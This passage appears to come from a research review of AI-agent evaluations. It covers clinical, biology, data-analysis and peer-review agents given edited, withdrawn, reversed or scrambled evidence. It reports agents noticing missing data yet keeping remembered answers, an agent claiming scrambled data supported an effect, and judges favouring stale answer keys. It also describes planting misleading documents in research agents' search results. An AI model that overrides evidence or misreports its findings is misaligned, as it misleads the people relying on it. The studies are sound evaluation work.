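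Across the six models, the rank correlation between coverage and sensitivity was −0.49, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exactly reversed. With so few models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong 36% of the time (p = 0.36), so the results don't establish that models with better coverage respond less to edits. Models with equal coverage can also differ in sensitivity. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored 0.575 on coverage, but GPT-5.4 scored 0.31 on sensitivity and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.39.

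Turk also ran the models as agents that opened the record one section at a time, using 100 cases with edited surgical histories. Scores rose for five of the six models, with the largest rise for Sonnet 4.6 (0.07 to 0.27). GPT-5.4 stayed at 0.05, although it opened mostly the same sections as the others. Much of the gain came from half scores. GPT-5's half scores rose from 9% to 31% of cases, and its full scores from 2% to 8%. Grok 4.20's half scores rose from 24% to 36%, while its full scores stayed at 5%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models mentioning the change without acting on it.

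Three medical professionals scored 100 of the results without seeing the judge's scores. The judge matched their majority verdict on 69, with a kappa of 0.46. Agreement was little better than chance for surgical history (kappa 0.16) and deleted biomarkers (0.07). The average scores were much closer. For surgical history, the judge's average was 0.10 and the professionals' was 0.09. The judge's scores are therefore more useful for describing a whole set of cases than for deciding whether a model handled a particular patient correctly.

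The professionals also flagged 37 of the 100 cases as medically incoherent, including 29 of the 49 with edited surgical histories. In some of these, the edit added an operation meant to cure a patient whose cancer had already spread. A model that rightly ignored the operation would score 0. Scores were also low in the coherent surgical cases, but there were only 20 of those across six models. The very low scores for surgical history may therefore reflect faulty edits as well as unresponsive models. Turk plans to give half credit to a model that identifies the contradiction and leaves its advice unchanged.

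### Biology answers when the evidence disappears or reverses

Zhang and Li tested AI scientists, which are agents that plan an analysis, write and run code, and interpret the results. The main test has 18 multiple-choice questions about single-cell data, which record how active each gene is in individual cells. For each question, Zhang and Li chose in advance a reference statistic, a calculation that identifies the option the data support. They then made three altered versions of the data:

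- a null edit, which shuffles the cells and genes and renames the samples, so the answer stays the same
- a withdrawn version, which removes the evidence needed to choose an answer
- a reversed version, which supports a different option

Zhang and Li recalculated the statistic on every version to confirm that the edit had worked. A statistic could settle only 22 of the benchmark's 193 questions, and they dropped four of those because the original data didn't support the official answer.

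One question is which of four genes identifies endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in hamstring tendon. The statistic is each gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average activity in all other cells. In the original data, PECAM1 has the highest value and is the right answer. The withdrawn version contains no data on PECAM1. The reversed version swaps PECAM1's values with those of another gene, PAX7, so PAX7 becomes the right answer.

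All 16 runs chose PECAM1 both on the original data and after Zhang and Li deleted it, and 11 still chose it after the swap. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that "PECAM1 is not in the dataset's gene list" and then chose it as "the only option left".

Across all the questions, the Claude agents reported in 35% of withdrawn runs that the data could not settle the question, but in 84% of those runs they still gave the original answer. Zhang and Li call this *noticing without acting*. A lending agent would do this if it noted that the earnings figure was missing and still reported a ratio of 3.0.

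The answer format caused some of this behaviour. When Zhang and Li added an option for insufficient data, the Claude agents chose it in 57% of runs with data withdrawn and in none with the original data. Multiple-choice tests can therefore make agents look less responsive than they would be in a written report, where they can say that evidence is missing.

To combine the results, Zhang and Li define *evidence-grounded accuracy* (EGA). In slightly simplified notation, it is

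EGA = Pr[a(E) = c and (a(W) ≠ a(E) or flag(W)) and a(R) = c′]

E, W and R are the original, withdrawn and reversed data, and a is the agent's answer to each. E supports c, and R supports c′. The term flag(W) means the agent reported that W could not support an answer. An agent gets credit only if it answers c for E, responds to the missing evidence in W and answers c′ for R.

| Agent | Accuracy with data | Accuracy without data | Followed reversed data | EGA |
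|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |
| Biomni (using Sonnet 5) | 100% | not tested | 67% | 39% |

The first three agents averaged 95% accuracy with the data, 83% without it and 41% on EGA. Chance and surface changes can't explain the gap, because the agents gave the same answer 98% of the time after a null edit, as often as they did when rerun on unchanged data.

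Haiku 4.5 was the least accurate agent but had the highest EGA. Part of its lead came from cases where evidence was removed and it changed its answer without reporting that anything was missing. Every agent scores between 17% and 28% on a stricter version of the measure that requires agents to report missing evidence. The test had only 18 questions, so small differences between agents mean little.

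### How agents reached the right answer

An agent's responses to the withdrawn and reversed data suggest how it reached its original answer.

| Response to withdrawn data | Response to reversed data | Likely route to the original answer |
|---|---|---|
| changes its answer or reports the gap | follows the new evidence | analysing the data |
| keeps its answer | follows the new evidence | ruling out the other options |
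| keeps its answer | keeps its answer | remembering the answer |
| changes its answer or reports the gap | keeps its answer | unclear |

Fewer than half of the correct runs fit the first pattern. About a fifth fit the second, and a similar share fit the third. A few runs fit none of them because the agent chose a third option or gave no answer after the reversal. These are patterns in the answers, so they can't confirm what happened inside the model.

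Ruling out the other options is sometimes good reasoning. If one of four genes must be right and an agent finds that the three in the data don't fit, it makes sense to choose the missing fourth. The agent gets no credit for this under EGA unless it also reports that the evidence is missing, so EGA can underestimate how much an agent relied on the data.

To test the role of memory, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the questions and their data. The Claude agents' accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to guessing. With data, it fell only from 94% to 91%, so the agents could still do the analysis. The share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%, and EGA rose from 39% to 69%.

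This suggests that the agents often failed to follow the evidence because they already had an answer from memory. Hiding the names removes other clues too, so remembered biology may not be the whole explanation. The models in MemoReason rarely relied on remembered facts, perhaps because its documents state the new facts in words, while Zhang and Li's agents had to calculate them.

### When an agent is right to doubt the data

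A scientist may have good reason to distrust data that contradict well-established biology. One test question is which retinal cells express RHO, the gene for the light-sensitive pigment in rod cells. In the reversed data, RHO is most active in cone cells. Sonnet 5 concluded that "the RHO column looks mis-annotated" and answered rods. This counts as a failure on the test, although a biologist given the same file might agree with Sonnet.

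Zhang and Li reply that most runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict. They also found that agents followed biologically ordinary reversals, such as a change in the proportions of cell types, only slightly more often than reversals in general (67% against 61%). If reasonable doubt were the main reason agents kept their original answers, the difference should be larger. This second reply is weaker than the first because the comparison uses only a few questions.

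The objection therefore justifies some individual answers but probably not the overall result. It is also a reason to compare more than final answers. If only final answers are compared, an agent that reports a suspicious column gets the same score as one that ignores it when both answer "rods". Comparing claims would identify the first agent's report as a new claim about the data, which a tester could count as an appropriate response.

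Agents can also trust new material too readily. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested agents that search for sources and write long reports. They altered the agents' search results by adding documents that argued for a false conclusion. Adding one such document raised the share of reports that adopted the false conclusion from zero to an average of 54.7% across six combinations of agent program and model. Reports that only mentioned, quoted or rejected the conclusion did not count, so the measure separates repeating a claim from accepting it.

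The agents were most vulnerable to misleading documents late in their work. They adopted the false conclusion in 85.5% of reports when the documents appeared just before they wrote the report, compared with 40.5% when the documents appeared at the start. Five models had classified every document as misleading when asked to check it separately, so being able to spot a bad source did not reliably keep the false conclusion out of the final report.

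An agent that follows every change in its input would do well on Zhang and Li's reversals and badly on Zhu and colleagues' false documents. A tester should therefore state whether the agent is supposed to accept the file as given or check it against other sources.

### Why AI judges rewarded the old answer

After a reversal, the benchmark still used its original answer key, which no longer matched the data, so an agent that ignored the reversal got full credit and one that followed it got none. Zhang and Li tested whether AI judges would do better, since they can read an agent's analysis as well as its answer. They gave two judges the question, the original key and a shortened record of each run, but didn't mention that the data might have changed.

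They measured how often a judge preferred the better response:

flip AUC = Pr[M(r⁺) > M(r⁻)] + ½ Pr[M(r⁺) = M(r⁻)]

M is the judge's score, r⁺ is a run that followed the reversed data, and r⁻ is one that did not. A value of 1 means the judge always scores r⁺ higher, 0.5 means it scores neither consistently higher, and 0 means it always scores r⁻ higher.

| Scoring method | Flip AUC, standard instructions | Flip AUC, revised instructions |
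|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's answer key | 0.11 | not applicable |
| Claude Opus 5.5 as judge | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol as judge | 0.10 | 0.73 |

The judges did no better than the answer key until Zhang and Li revised the judges' instructions. Under the revised instructions, matching the key is not enough, and answers without support from the agent's own analysis must score low. In one run, Sonnet 5 found that the gene TMPRSS2 was missing and called its answer "a low-confidence extrapolation". The Opus judge gave the run 6 out of 10 under the standard instructions and 2 under the revised ones.

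The two judges agreed perfectly on which answers were correct because both relied on the same outdated answer key. Agreement between judges is weak evidence that they are right. After changing the agent's input, the tester needs to update the key or leave it out.

Judges are more reliable when the question is narrow. Zhu and colleagues' judge classified whether a report endorsed one specific false conclusion, and it matched human labels on 99.7% of 300 reports. Turk's judge chose between three scores, one of which covered several kinds of response, and most of its disagreements with the professionals involved the half score. For a loan memo, asking whether it recommends approval should work better than asking how well it reflects lower earnings.

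Scoring against a fixed answer key can also miss a correct response to an edit when the agent's original answer is slightly wrong. Zhang and Li's second test used four synthetic genetics problems with numerical answers. One asked for the difference between a group of cases and a group of controls, so swapping the groups should reverse the sign. Opus 5.5's estimate changed from 1.87 to −1.87. The true values were 2.40 and −2.40, so the official grader marked both estimates wrong, but comparing them with each other shows that the agent responded correctly to the swap.

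### Conclusions drawn from scrambled data

Rewolinski and colleagues tested whether an agent can tell a real pattern from noise. They gave GPT-5.2-Codex eleven datasets, each with a yes-or-no research question, such as whether a lower ratio of students to teachers goes with better school results. The agent scored each answer from 0 for a firm no to 100 for a firm yes. The researchers then shuffled each column separately, which destroys any relationship between the columns.

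They ran the agent 100 times on the real data and 100 times on the scrambled data. Each run also included one of five changes that should not affect the answer, such as adding irrelevant columns, hiding the column names or telling the agent that the answer was probably yes. The results then had to pass two checks:

- The Yes check requires the average score on the real data to be above 50 by more than chance would explain.
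- The Overlap check requires the scores on real and scrambled data to differ clearly.

The second check uses

overlap = ∫ min(f(x), g(x)) dx

where f and g are the distributions of scores on the real and scrambled data. The result is 0 if they have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical. Rewolinski and colleagues required a value below 0.2.

Five datasets passed both checks and five failed both. The question about school results passed only the Yes check. Its average score was 55.8, slightly higher than the 53.5 for a question about gender and mortgage approval, but its overlap was 0.28, compared with 0.10 for the mortgage question. The agent leaned towards yes on both questions, but only its mortgage scores were clearly different from its scores on noise.

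Failing both checks doesn't mean the agent made a mistake, because the right answer may be no. A good agent would then give low scores to both versions of the data, but so would an agent that always answers no. Adding a real effect to the data can distinguish these agents. When Rewolinski and colleagues added effects of known size, the agent's scores rose on most datasets. The scores fell on two datasets where the added effect ran opposite to the one in the question, so the agent was responding to the effect's direction as well as its presence.

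Comparing claims would make some failures easier to understand. On one scrambled dataset, the agent examined whether having children reduces extramarital affairs. Its two tests gave p-values of 0.78 and 0.87, which are no evidence of an effect, but it concluded that the data supported an effect and scored its answer 80. It had calculated new figures from the scrambled data and then drawn a conclusion they didn't support, much as in the partial lending memo. In other runs, the agent tried several statistical tests and relied on the most favourable one.

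In a separate experiment, an AI judge rated how similar the choice of variables, the statistical model and the conclusion were from run to run. The choice of the main variables was the most stable step of the analysis, and the conclusion was the least stable.

A second agent reviewed each analysis and predicted how many of 100 similar analyses would give a higher score. The correlation between its predictions and the actual results was only 0.34 on real data and 0.18 on scrambled data, so asking an agent did not replace repeated runs as a way to measure how stable a result is. For eight of the 11 datasets, five to ten runs gave the same classification as the full 100 more than 95% of the time. The mortgage question needed about 100 runs. The school question's classification matched the full result less than half the time with fewer than about 50 runs.

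Human analysts disagree too. In an earlier project, 29 teams analysed whether football players with darker skin receive more red cards. Three data scientists scored the teams' reports on the same scale as the agent's runs, and 76% of the reports favoured yes, compared with 86% of the runs. The teams' scores were also more spread out, so variation between an agent's runs can come from a difficult question as well as an unreliable agent.

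### Peer reviews of papers with planted flaws

Dycke and Gurevych's test is closest to comparing full reports. They used a language model to extract the results, conclusions and findings from 133 accepted AI papers and to link each statement to those that support it. They then made 391 flawed versions of the papers, each edited to break one of these links. In one, they lowered a score in a results table from 0.907 to 0.807, so the table no longer supported the paper's conclusion. Another 540 versions had null edits, such as British spellings, passive sentences or a different layout.

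Dycke and Gurevych tested 12 automatic reviewers, built on models from 2025 or earlier. A good review of a flawed version of a paper should have more comments about soundness, a smaller share of positive statements and a lower overall score than the review of the original. None of the 12 reviewers responded significantly more to the flaws than to the null edits on any of these measures.

To confirm that the test could detect a good reviewer, Dycke and Gurevych simulated one by paraphrasing the original review, adding a comment about the flaw and lowering the score. The simulated reviewer passed easily, but it was much more consistent than the real reviewers they measured. After a null edit, 96% of its statements matched those in the original review, compared with 27% to 57% for the real reviewers. An extra comment is easy to detect when the rest of the review stays the same, but it can go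 undetected when many other statements change too. The test therefore shows that the flaws had little average effect on the reviews, though some reviewers may have noticed individual flaws.

Checking whether a review mentions the specific flaw answers that question more directly. *ProReviewer* (2026) reports the results of this check for newer reviewers on 115 of the flawed papers. The best system listed the planted error among the paper's weaknesses in 27% of cases, and the others did so in 2% to 21%. Some errors appeared in the best system's working notes but not in its final review, which is another case of an agent noticing a problem without acting on it.

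The instructions also affect how many errors a model finds. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026), two open-weight models found 12.1% of 145 errors inserted into conference papers. Adding a one-sentence instruction to verify the paper raised this to 22.2%.

Newer models can do much better. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and GPT-5.5 caught 71. The weakest of the 11 systems caught 30, and together the systems caught 93. For the seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information that a careful reviewer should ask for. One paper, for example, no longer stated that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system asked about this.

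These results aren't directly comparable with Dycke and Gurevych's, because the papers and errors were different. Litvak also didn't measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, and a reviewer that makes about 50 comments per paper will find some errors just because it comments on so much. Having it review the original papers as well would show which comments it made only when the errors were present.
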